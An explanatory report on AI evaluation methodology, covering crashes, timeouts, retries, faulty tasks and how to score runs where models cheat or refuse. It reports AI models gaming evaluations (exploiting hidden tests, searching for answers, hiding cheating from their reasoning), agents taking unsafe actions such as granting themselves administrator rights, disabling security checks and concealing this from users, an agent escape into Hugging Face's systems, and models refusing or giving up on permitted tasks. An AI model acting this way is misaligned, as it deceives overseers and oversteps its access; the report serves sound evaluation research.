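A run may crash on one machine and succeed on another. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Its system ended a run the moment it used more than the task's recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

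This led to the experiment with six resource settings described earlier. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to no limit. The number of crashes was a poor guide to this effect, because tripling the resources prevented most of the crashes, but most of the rise in successes came with further increases. During those further increases, successes rose more than twice as much as errors fell, so more than half of the extra successes must have come from runs that would otherwise have failed without crashing. An evaluator who kept the strict limit and repeated every crashed run would have missed those successes.

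One Terminal-Bench task closely resembles the example with approaches A and B. The AI model has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install large data science packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory during the installation, before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. If a model varies between the two approaches, repeating its crashed runs selects for the runs where it writes the mathematics from scratch.

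The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. It recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and ending the run only if it exceeds a higher limit. It recommends making the gap between the two large enough to absorb short spikes but small enough that the score hardly changes. For Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Anthropic also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match.

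This advice is meant for fair comparisons between models. A rule-out claim is different, because an attacker who runs out of memory can rent a bigger machine. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore have reason to set generous limits, even if this makes the test easier.

### Timeouts

A run that times out may already have solved the task. Buchanan and colleagues graded whatever the agents had produced when time ran out on Terminal-Bench, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed. An evaluator who records every timeout as a failure would miss these successes. For the weakest agents, timeouts were more common than wrong answers, so their low scores may partly reflect the time limit. Buchanan and colleagues removed roughly 27% of all runs from this analysis because of infrastructure failures.

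Problems at the model's provider can also cause timeouts. When a request to a model fails, Inspect repeats it, by default without limit, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*. The model keeps its place in the task, so these retries are much less of a problem than restarting the run. But the waiting counts towards Inspect's ordinary time limit, so on a busy day a run can spend much of its time waiting for the provider, time out and count as a failure. Inspect has a separate "working limit" that leaves out most of the waiting, and UK AISI recommends setting both limits. Anthropic hasn't measured the effect, but has the impression that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because providers respond more slowly at busy times. It suggests doing runs at different times of day and on different days.

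### A procedure for retries

1. Log every launch. Record the task, the start time and the machine before the model begins, and add how the run ended. The number of launches should equal the scored runs plus the unscored runs of each kind. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up software, publishes an account like this for eight of its agents. It lists 768 scored runs, 215 runs that failed because of the model provider's service, 108 that the infrastructure cancelled, 26 with other faults, and 65 valid runs that it didn't need. Readers can see that 35% of the runs didn't count. They can also check the rule for choosing among valid runs, which was to take the three most recent for each agent and task, whatever their scores.

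2. Cap the retries. In the example with two approaches, a quarter of all attempts crash. Without retries, 25% of runs have no result. One retry reduces this to about 6%, and two to under 2%. The score is equally wrong in all three cases, but the data look more and more complete. *AGIBenchmark* allows one rerun after an infrastructure fault. If the run still has no score, it reports the overall result twice, counting that run as a failure and as a success. None of its 1,080 runs needed this.

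3. Keep the first attempt. Inspect has a command for running many evaluations together that retries failed evaluations up to ten times. According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, it then deletes the log files of the failed attempts unless the evaluator turns this off. With the first attempts saved, the evaluator can also calculate the score with every crashed first attempt counted as a failure and then as a success. The sample protocol in the previous section needs this addition. Its cautious score counts a crashed run as a success only if it still crashes after two repeats. If the bug hits approach A, that cautious score is 27.8%, well below the true rate of 35%. Counting every crashed first attempt as a success gives 45%.

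4. Compare retried runs with unretried ones, looking at more than their scores. UK AISI advises evaluators to check that the two groups don't have significantly different results. In the example, this check would find nothing wrong. Every repeat starts afresh, so retried and unretried runs both pass 43.3% of the time. If the software resumed the crashed B runs instead, they would pass 10% of the time and the others 43.3%, which looks suspicious even though the overall score would be correct. It is more informative to compare what the model did before the crash. All the crashed first attempts took approach B, but only a third of the finished ones did. Length is also worth comparing, since, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, random errors can hit long runs more often. If the crashed attempts differ from the others within the same task, the evaluator should follow the sample protocol's rule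 for a faulty scaffold and repeat every run that the fault could have affected.

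## Telling a model's failure from a fault in the test

A crash usually leaves an error code, but many other faults don't. The run finishes normally and the grader marks it as a failure, so someone has to read the transcript to decide whether the failure came from the model or from the test.

### Three kinds of failure

METR's elicitation guidelines of March 2024 set out the first detailed procedure for this decision. Under the guidelines, a score should reflect what a model could do after moderate further work on prompts, tools and training, because a determined user or someone who stole the model might do that work. The guidelines divide failures into three kinds.

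| Kind | How to recognise it | Examples | What to do during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it on almost any task | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left | Fix the fault and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | It has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, or can't use information from earlier in the run | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix it on the development tasks |
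| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task might do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix the main cases on the development tasks and leave the rest as failures |

Bugs are always spurious, but a model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR gives three signs that a habit is spurious: an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, a language model could learn to recognise it, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. A model therefore has a spurious problem if it consistently underestimates how many tokens its plans will use, but a real one if its estimates err in both directions.

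Even with these signs, two careful reviewers could easily classify the same transcript differently. Under the guidelines, giving up on a task with plenty of tokens left is a spurious failure, giving up too easily on one approach is a tradeoff, and losing track of the goal is a real failure.

Under the guidelines, a third party can read the test transcripts to confirm that every run counted as a failure has a summary of what went wrong, and that the failure wasn't one the evaluator should have fixed. The evaluator must also describe every run that got less than the best possible score. Nobody has to do the same for successful runs, although the guidelines list warning signs of inflated scores, such as success on a very hard task. Before excluding a high-scoring task, an evaluator should also have specific evidence that the model had memorised the solution.

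### A rule against lowering the score

METR's guidelines say that evaluators should not lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. If the score is significantly lower afterwards, METR considers this evidence of gaming, because discarding a failed run raises the pass rate and repeating one can only raise it or leave it unchanged. If the score falls, someone must have discarded or repeated successful runs.

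Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 runs, and the evaluator decides that 20 of the 70 failures are spurious. Discarding those 20 leaves 30 passes in 80 runs, or 37.5%. Fixing and repeating them gives the same score on average if the model does as well on them as on the other 80. Counting them as successes gives 50%. The guidelines allow the evaluator to repeat the runs or count them as successes, and neither choice lowers the score.

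This protects a rule-out claim, for which an inflated score is the safer error. But the rule doesn't limit overestimates, and an overestimate can hide a danger. If an evaluator credits an old model with 50% instead of 37.5%, and a new model then scores 50% without any such adjustment, the new model will seem no better than the old one.

A lower score also isn't proof of gaming. Under the sample protocol, an evaluator who fixes a broken task repeats all its runs, including the successful ones. If a model passes 3 of 6 runs, and the fix leaves its chance of success at 50%, it will pass fewer than 3 of the 6 repeats 34% of the time. Some repairs should lower the score, such as correcting a grader that accepts wrong answers. METR lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by rescoring runs in which the model had cheated, and published both the old and new figures. Requiring every evaluator to publish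 both figures, whether the score goes up or down, makes more sense than treating only decreases as suspicious.

### How METR's practice has changed

METR called its 2024 recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them, or tested whether the different types of failure behave as it assumed.

METR's guidelines tell evaluators to fix every spurious failure that appears during the test. Later, in November 2025, METR instead kept seven faulty tasks in its main estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reported the estimate without them as a check. METR's standard method for cheating is now to count the run as a failure.

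In 2026, several of METR's evaluations used few tasks and relied partly on other evidence. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of the general trend and information from Anthropic. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. In November, METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on one task, a version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview.

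With so few tasks, each decision about a fault matters more. If an evaluator gives five tasks equal weight and mistakes a fault in one of them for a limit of the model, a fifth of the evidence is wrong. But a team with only five tasks can read the transcripts much more thoroughly than a team with a thousand runs.

### What transcripts reveal

The UK AI Security Institute studied 6,390 hacking runs by nine models from two developers. It labelled the models A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest. Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noted anything that suggested a bug or poor elicitation. They then measured the length of every transcript, counted messages and tool calls, and searched for particular phrases. They also had a language model label messages from ten solved and ten unsolved tasks.

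The most serious fault showed up in the transcript lengths. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed this into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader had marked these runs as ordinary failures. Since B4 hadn't tried to solve the tasks, the institute concluded that it couldn't say whether the model was able to.

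B5 refused in 10% of its runs, and 31% of its transcripts contained a policy warning from the developer. (AISI's shorter summary attributes the refusals and the warnings to two different agents, but in the full case study both figures belong to B5.)

Other models started a task and then gave up. On the unsolved tasks, 20–60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do. A1 also resigned from one task. Under METR's guidelines, giving up is a spurious failure if the model still has plenty of tokens. But a model may also give up because it has run out of ideas, which is a real limit. An evaluator can't tell which is the cause from the transcripts alone, and the institute acknowledged that it didn't know which problems a different prompt or scaffold would solve. To find out, an evaluator has to rerun the task with a different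 prompt and see whether the model gets further.

The study also found a possible fault that would be hard to spot in any single transcript. The institute had set the reasoning models to think hard before acting, but A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning allowance, so their scores may understate what they can do.

### Finding faulty tasks

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects examples of faults that distort scores in both directions. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. On a hacking test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Other scores were inflated because agents found the answers to hacking puzzles in online write-ups.

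Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and helps a simulated customer. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Two language models then judged whether the failures were the agent's fault, and people checked every task. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine contradicted the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. τ-Bench Airline doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but the same method could find broken tasks in evaluations that do.

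Removing the 25 faulty tasks from a 50-task test raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score was the share of tasks on which a model would succeed five times out of five. Most of the increase came from dividing by fewer tasks. The average was equivalent to about 10.4 tasks out of 50 before the removal and 10 out of 25 after it, so the models had earned almost nothing on the faulty tasks. Removing any 25 tasks that the models nearly always failed would have roughly doubled the score, even if those tasks had no faults. The evidence that these tasks were faulty comes from the review of each one, not from the increase.

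### How accurate automated reviewers are

People can't read every transcript of a large test, so evaluators often use language models to flag the ones that need attention. The models' accuracy varies a great deal with what they are used to detect.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, built a tool to detect refusals on a set of hacking tasks. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed many refusals because models phrase them in different ways. They then had a language model sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 runs, it chose the same category as a researcher 99% of the time.

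The table compares this reviewer with those of Kirgis and colleagues and of METR.

| What the reviewer looked for | Flags that people confirmed | Known cases it found |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (Dubois and colleagues) | over 99% | over 99% |
| Faulty tasks, GPT-5 (Kirgis and colleagues) | 66% | 92% |
| Faulty tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Kirgis and colleagues) | 73% | 96% |
| Cheating, GPT-5 (METR) | 52% (14 of 27) | 95% |
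| Deliberate underperformance, GPT-5 (METR) | none of 7 | 79% |

In METR's two rows, the confirmed flags come from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs, while the known cases come from earlier collections of examples. The figures for faulty tasks may also be too favourable, because people checked the tasks after the language models had suggested where the faults were.

These reviewers are good at narrowing down what people need to read, but they aren't accurate enough to exclude runs or tasks on their own, except perhaps for refusals. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks, and people confirmed faults in only 23 of those. An evaluator who dropped all 35 would have discarded 12 sound tasks. Requiring GPT-5 and Claude to agree wouldn't have solved the problem, because at least six of the tasks that both flagged were sound.

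Human reviewers also disagree. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 airline tasks by hand and flagged 24. The two groups of reviewers agreed on 41 tasks, including 20 that both flagged.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that if language models are unreliable enough to need checking, evaluators must also check the models that do the checking. They reply that recognising a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task. The results for refusals support this, but deciding whether a task is fair can require as much expertise as solving it.

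### Why reading only failed runs isn't enough

Evaluators naturally start with failed runs, because a failure seems to need an explanation. But a grader that accepts wrong answers, or a task with the solution left in a folder, shows up mainly in successful runs. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to explain only the runs that fell short of the best score. The UK AI Security Institute chose only failed runs for its first reading. Kirgis and colleagues told their automated reviewers to stop if a run wasn't marked as a failure, and METR checked only failures when it looked for broken tasks in 2025.

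Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 tasks, but the grader wrongly rejects 4 of its correct solutions and wrongly accepts 4 incorrect ones. The errors cancel out, so the recorded score of 40% is right. A reviewer who reads only the failures finds the 4 rejected solutions and rescores them as successes, which raises the score to 48%. Each correction is justified, but the score is now 8 percentage points too high. A reviewer who also read the successes would find the 4 wrongly accepted solutions and bring the score back to 40%.

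### A fairer review

In the earlier sample protocol, two reviewers read the flagged runs mixed with a random tenth of the others, without seeing the outcome or the model's name. These steps extend the protocol to faults that no automatic check has flagged.

1. Sample successes and failures separately, and scale up the results. Suppose 60 of 300 runs pass. Reviewers read 30 successes and 30 failures, and find 3 wrong passes and 2 wrong failures. It might seem that the score is too high. But 3 of 30 successes implies about 6 wrong passes among all 60, while 2 of 30 failures implies about 16 wrong failures among all 240. The corrected score is 70 of 300, or 23%, compared with the recorded 20%. Such small samples give only rough estimates. If reviewers find no faults in *n* randomly chosen runs, they can be 95% confident that the true share of faulty runs is below about 3/*n*, which is 10% for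 30 runs and 5% for 60.

2. Have reviewers record their own verdict, with the passage that supports it, before they see the score. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people who check an automated reviewer shouldn't know its answers or what the researchers hope to find. They also recommend checking runs that it didn't flag, since otherwise nobody will discover what it misses.

3. Report how often the two reviewers agree. Simple agreement can be misleading when faults are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 5% of runs at random will agree on 90.5% of them. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

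kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two groups who checked the airline tasks agreed 82% of the time and would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, so their kappa is 0.64. With that much disagreement, an evaluator should calculate the score separately from each reviewer's verdicts.

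4. Apply every fix to every model. METR's estimates gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon 18% longer than GPT-5's. If METR had removed the seven faulty tasks only for the newer model, the difference would have appeared to be 52%. When it removed them for both, each model's horizon rose by about 28%, and the comparison hardly changed.

Evaluators can't always rerun an old model on a repaired task, because developers withdraw old models. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too weak when released to affect the trend. When an old model can't be rerun, evaluators can drop the repaired task from both models' scores when comparing it with another model.

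Reviewers also need a way to record that they can't tell what went wrong. The sample protocol's rule for odd transcripts can then apply. Without this option, reviewers may guess, and their guesses are likely to follow their expectations about the model.

### Faults that reveal unsafe behaviour

A run with a broken environment may be useless for measuring how well a model does a task but still show how it behaves when something goes wrong. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) created such faults deliberately. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching a document from a website, and simulated one of seven errors, such as a missing file, a lack of permission to open it, or a "page not found" response from the website. Nobody tried to trick the agents or asked them to do anything harmful.

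In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a simulated error (64.85%), the agent took at least one unsafe action that Jha and colleagues rated as medium or high severity. Agents searched unrelated private files, gave themselves administrator rights, switched off security checks on web connections and emailed strangers. They didn't tell the user about roughly half of these actions. In 406 successful runs without an error, Jha and colleagues found only one medium-severity action and no high-severity ones.

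In one run, an agent that wasn't allowed to open a file searched the computer and found that it had administrator rights. It used them to print the system's settings, which contained both the secret stored in the file and the researchers' access key for OpenAI's models. It then reported the secret without opening the file.

A language model graded the runs, and its labels for 260 actions matched those of human experts, who judged blind, 96.5% of the time. A second language model checked 150 of the runs graded as unsafe and agreed about 82% of them, so the true share could be somewhat lower than 64.85%. The share also depends heavily on the mix of errors. For each agent system running GPT-5, 120 of the 228 runs with errors involved a missing web page, but 72 GPT-5 runs in which a page loaded without the requested details produced only four unsafe actions. The 64.85% therefore does not estimate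 how often agents behave unsafely when an ordinary evaluation breaks.

Even so, the experiment shows that discarding broken runs could hide unsafe behaviour. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, a missing file or a wrong permission is a bug, and the evaluator may fix it and run the task again, which is reasonable when measuring capability. But suppose 50 of 1,000 runs hit such an error, and agents behave unsafely as often as in the experiment. About 32 of the 50 would contain unsafe behaviour, compared with two or three of the other 950. Discarding the broken runs would remove more than 90% of the runs with unsafe behaviour. A rule that discards unusually long runs would have a similar effect, because runs with unsafe behaviour tended to be longer than other runs with errors.

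Some unsafe actions in broken runs are also evidence of capability. An agent that gets around a permission it was never meant to bypass has shown a skill that matters in a hacking test, even if its task was impossible. Evaluators can use the repaired run for the capability score and keep the original transcript for a separate safety review. They can also report how many broken runs they reviewed and how many contained unsafe behaviour.

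## Runs in which the model cheated, refused or behaved oddly

When a fault in the test spoils a run, an evaluator can often fix the fault and rerun the task. Runs in which the model cheated, refused or seemed to hold back are harder to replace, because the model may do the same thing again. In June 2026, METR's estimate for one model varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

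### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version without safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. METR then ran the model on its usual time horizon tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

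| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Discarding these runs left no data for several informative long tasks. METR makes six runs of each task, so a task normally drops out only if the model cheats in all six. A model that cheated at random in one run out of eight would cheat in all six runs on about one task in 260,000, so the cheating must have clustered in particular tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had reported the same pattern a year earlier. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a large set of software tasks but in every run of one AI research task. On the research tasks, the model could see the whole scoring program,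 which made it easier to exploit. METR thought the difficulty of these tasks might also have contributed.

Losing those tasks matters because METR can't locate the 50% point without tasks that the model sometimes fails. With several gone, very different curves fit the remaining results about equally well. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success causes a similar problem, because the model then seems to pass so many long tasks that the curve reaches 50% far outside the range METR can measure.

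METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Only the 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit, and its confidence interval extends above it. That estimate also depends on the assumptions that GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated and that METR caught all the cheating, since a missed case counts as a genuine pass. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

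METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The judgement is reasonable, but this evidence is weaker than a working test would have been. A trend shows what to expect of a typical new model, and evaluators test each model partly in case it isn't typical. How to interpret the benchmark scores also depends on how OpenAI had treated cheating in its own runs.

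### Which runs involve cheating

Evaluators need to define cheating before they can choose how to score it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it actually works, in a way that undermines the measurement. Both work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. Their definition applies whether or not the model knew it was doing anything wrong. According to NIST's *Background* to the project, only the evaluator's intention matters for the validity of a measurement. That makes sense for a capability score, because a pass obtained through a loophole is equally poor evidence of skill whether or not the model knew. The model's understanding matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model with real work.

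Some cases are unclear under any definition. In 2025, METR saw agents try to read the answers to a programming contest from a place where they wrongly believed them to be stored. METR counted this as cheating but admitted that it might not be, since there was nothing to find. On another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden. METR couldn't tell whether the models were cheating or had forgotten the instruction, so it left the task out of its count.

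Clearer instructions help, and at NIST they led to fewer false alarms from automated reviewers. In one of its hacking tests, NIST had told models not to look up any further information about a software vulnerability. That ruled out downloading the software's source code, which human researchers often do. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the new instructions allow the download and state which shortcuts will count as failures.

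Even with a good definition, evaluators will miss some cases. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as minimums. When it later asked the models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time, and often their chain of thought hadn't mentioned it. AISI therefore also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

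Comparing the results of two detection methods gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. METR searched one set of runs for suspiciously high scores and, separately, had a language model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the score search found one more, and the language model found another two. If the methods miss cases independently of each other, the likely total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so both missed one case. These numbers are too small to rely on, but the same calculation would be more useful in a test with hundreds of flagged runs. It would still underestimate the total if both methods tend to miss the same well-hidden cases.

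### Failure, success or neither

Counting cheating as failure is appropriate when the test is for a specific skill. In one of NIST's hacking tests, the model has to exploit a known vulnerability and prove it by causing a certain effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes several models that caused the effect by cruder means, without using the vulnerability. At least 4.8% of the logs contained such a success. These models hadn't shown the skill being tested. But a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it, as Cursor's repeat test with the fixes blocked showed. Counting every shortcut as a failure can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, which is the more serious error for a rule-out claim.

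Counting cheating as success is appropriate when finding the flaw is itself the dangerous skill. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites this as a prominent example of reward hacking. If an evaluator scored such a run as a failure, breaking into a real company would lower a model's score on a hacking test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a completed task sets a lower bound on a model's ability. A break-in that nobody assigned also sets a lower bound.

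However, much of the cheating on hacking tests takes no hacking skill. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and checked every transcript. Some models probed the test infrastructure, but others just searched the internet for published solutions. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. The average score was 41.5% with these passes included and 26.1% with them counted as failures. Discarding those runs entirely would give about 31%.

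Discarding a run treats it as uninformative. That may be fair if the model comes across the answer before it has tried anything, but most runs with cheating contain some useful evidence. The transcript may show how far the model got honestly, how hard it found the task, or how skilfully it exploited the flaw. Models may also cheat more on tasks they can't solve. If so, discarding these runs removes mostly failures and makes the model look more capable than it is.

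NIST suggests that evaluators may be able to discard runs that break the rules if there are only a few, and score them automatically as failures if there are many. Suppose a model passes 60 of 300 runs without cheating. If it cheats in 2 of the others, discarding those gives a score of 20.1% and counting them as failures gives 20%, so the choice hardly matters. If it cheats in 100 of the others, discarding them gives 30% and counting them as failures still gives 20%. The advice is sound as long as the evaluator decides in advance how many is "a few", because otherwise they can pick between the two scores after seeing both.

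An evaluator also has to decide how to treat failed attempts to cheat, which NIST found to be much more common than successful ones. Suppose that out of 100 runs, a model passes 30 honestly, passes 10 by cheating, tries to cheat and fails in 20, and fails 40 without trying to cheat.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Count all cheating as failure | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Discard only the passes obtained by cheating | 30 of 90 (33%) |
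| Count passes obtained by cheating as successes | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Discard every run with an attempt to cheat | 30 of 70 (43%) |

Discarding every run in which the model tried to cheat gives a higher score than accepting all the cheating, because it removes twice as many failures as successes. The rule "discard cheating runs" could mean either of the two discarding rules in the table, whose scores differ by 10 points.

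The right choice depends on the claim that the evaluator wants to support.

| Claim | The model looked up the answer | The model broke into the system that held the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It can exploit a particular kind of vulnerability | Failure | Failure, unless it used that kind of vulnerability |
| It lacks dangerous hacking skills | Block access to the answer and repeat | Success |
| It cannot automate AI research | Block access to the answer and repeat | Close the loophole and repeat, and report the break-in as evidence about hacking |
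| It keeps to the rules when nobody is watching | A violation | A serious violation |

METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to do AI research. A model that extracts the expected answer from hidden source code hasn't done the research, so counting the run as a success overstates its ability. Counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might still have been able to do the research. None of the three treatments measures how often the model would have succeeded without cheating, which is what METR needed to know.

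Repeating the task with the loophole closed is more reliable than telling the model not to cheat. When METR added such instructions to one task in 2025, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Kouremetis had more success with a strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and the cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. An evaluator who relied on the prompt could end up with fewer cases of cheating, but those cases could be harder to interpret.

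Technical barriers have a drawback too. NIST now runs its coding tests offline and allows only software installation and a few approved websites during hacking tests. Real attackers can use the whole internet, so an evaluator who relies on a restricted test to rule out a capability needs to give some reason to think the missing access wouldn't have helped. An evaluator who can't close the loophole or repeat the runs can report the score both ways, as the sample protocol does.

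### The same rule affects models differently

Even a rule applied equally to every model has a much larger effect on models that cheat often. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

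Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

To see how these differences could affect a capability score, suppose three models could each solve 60% of the tasks in another test without cheating. Suppose also that each cheats as often as it did in Gray Swan's scenarios, that cheating always earns a pass, and that each cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve.

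| Cheating rate | Count as failure | Count as success | Discard | Runs left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 59.5% | 60.3% | 60% | 99 |
| 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen) | 48.8% | 67.4% | 60% | 81 |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 22.3% | 85.1% | 60% | 37 |

All three models have the same ability. Counting cheating as failure makes the model that cheats most look by far the safest, and counting it as success makes that model look by far the most dangerous. Discarding the runs with cheating gives the right answer here only because cheating is assumed to be unrelated to ability. If the third model cheated on every task it couldn't solve and on some that it could, all its remaining runs would be successes and it would score 100%.

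Real differences between models can also be large. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, cheating raised some models' scores up to fivefold, while one model never cheated. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, so evaluators can't correct for this by assuming that more capable models cheat more. They also can't apply a cheating rate from one test to another. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate METR had detected in its usual type of scaffold, but on AISI's tasks it cheated slightly less often than the older GPT-5.4. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the task also affect how often a model cheats.

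This is a problem when evaluators compare models over time. If a developer trains a new version to cheat less but it is no more capable, its score will probably still rise under a rule that counts cheating as failure. A falling cheating rate might also mean that the model has learned to hide its cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that people would also notice more serious problems. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour. Evaluators therefore have to check a sample of each model's unflagged passes by hand before using a low cheating rate to compare scores.

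### Refusals

Refusals are good evidence of how the released product behaves, but poor evidence of what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Suppose a model refuses in 50 of 100 runs and passes 20 of the others. A user who gives up after a refusal gets what they want 20% of the time. The model succeeds in 40% of the runs where it tries, but that rate may not apply to the tasks it refused. Models are likely to refuse the requests that look most harmful, so the 40% may come mostly from milder tasks.

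The best solution is to test a version that rarely refuses. Anthropic says cybersecurity evaluations normally run models without the released product's safeguards. AISI gets developers' filters switched off for its hacking tests, and METR had the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may still refuse with the filters off, because developers also train models to refuse. Evaluators therefore need to record whether a filter or the model stopped each run. A filter that can't be switched off may require a different agreement with the developer, while a model that refuses may need a different prompt or further training.

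Repeating refused runs until one goes through can bias the results. When METR measured how often o3 planned to cheat, OpenAI's systems occasionally flagged a prompt as a policy violation, and METR ran it again. METR noted that the flags might have been more common when the model was cheating, which would make the measured cheating rates too low. If a model cheats in 70% of runs, and a filter blocks 30% of the cheating runs and no others, repeating the blocked runs gives a measured rate of 62%. Software settings that treat refusals as errors, such as the one in Inspect, can have the same effect without anyone noticing.

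Refusals belong in the score when the claim is about the released product, but a single refusal is weak evidence that a determined user would fail. Gray Swan also tests how well safeguards withstand attempts to get around them, and it puts the chance that one attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on biological weapons at 2.9%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 24 would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice they aren't independent, and a developer may notice the attempts and close the account.

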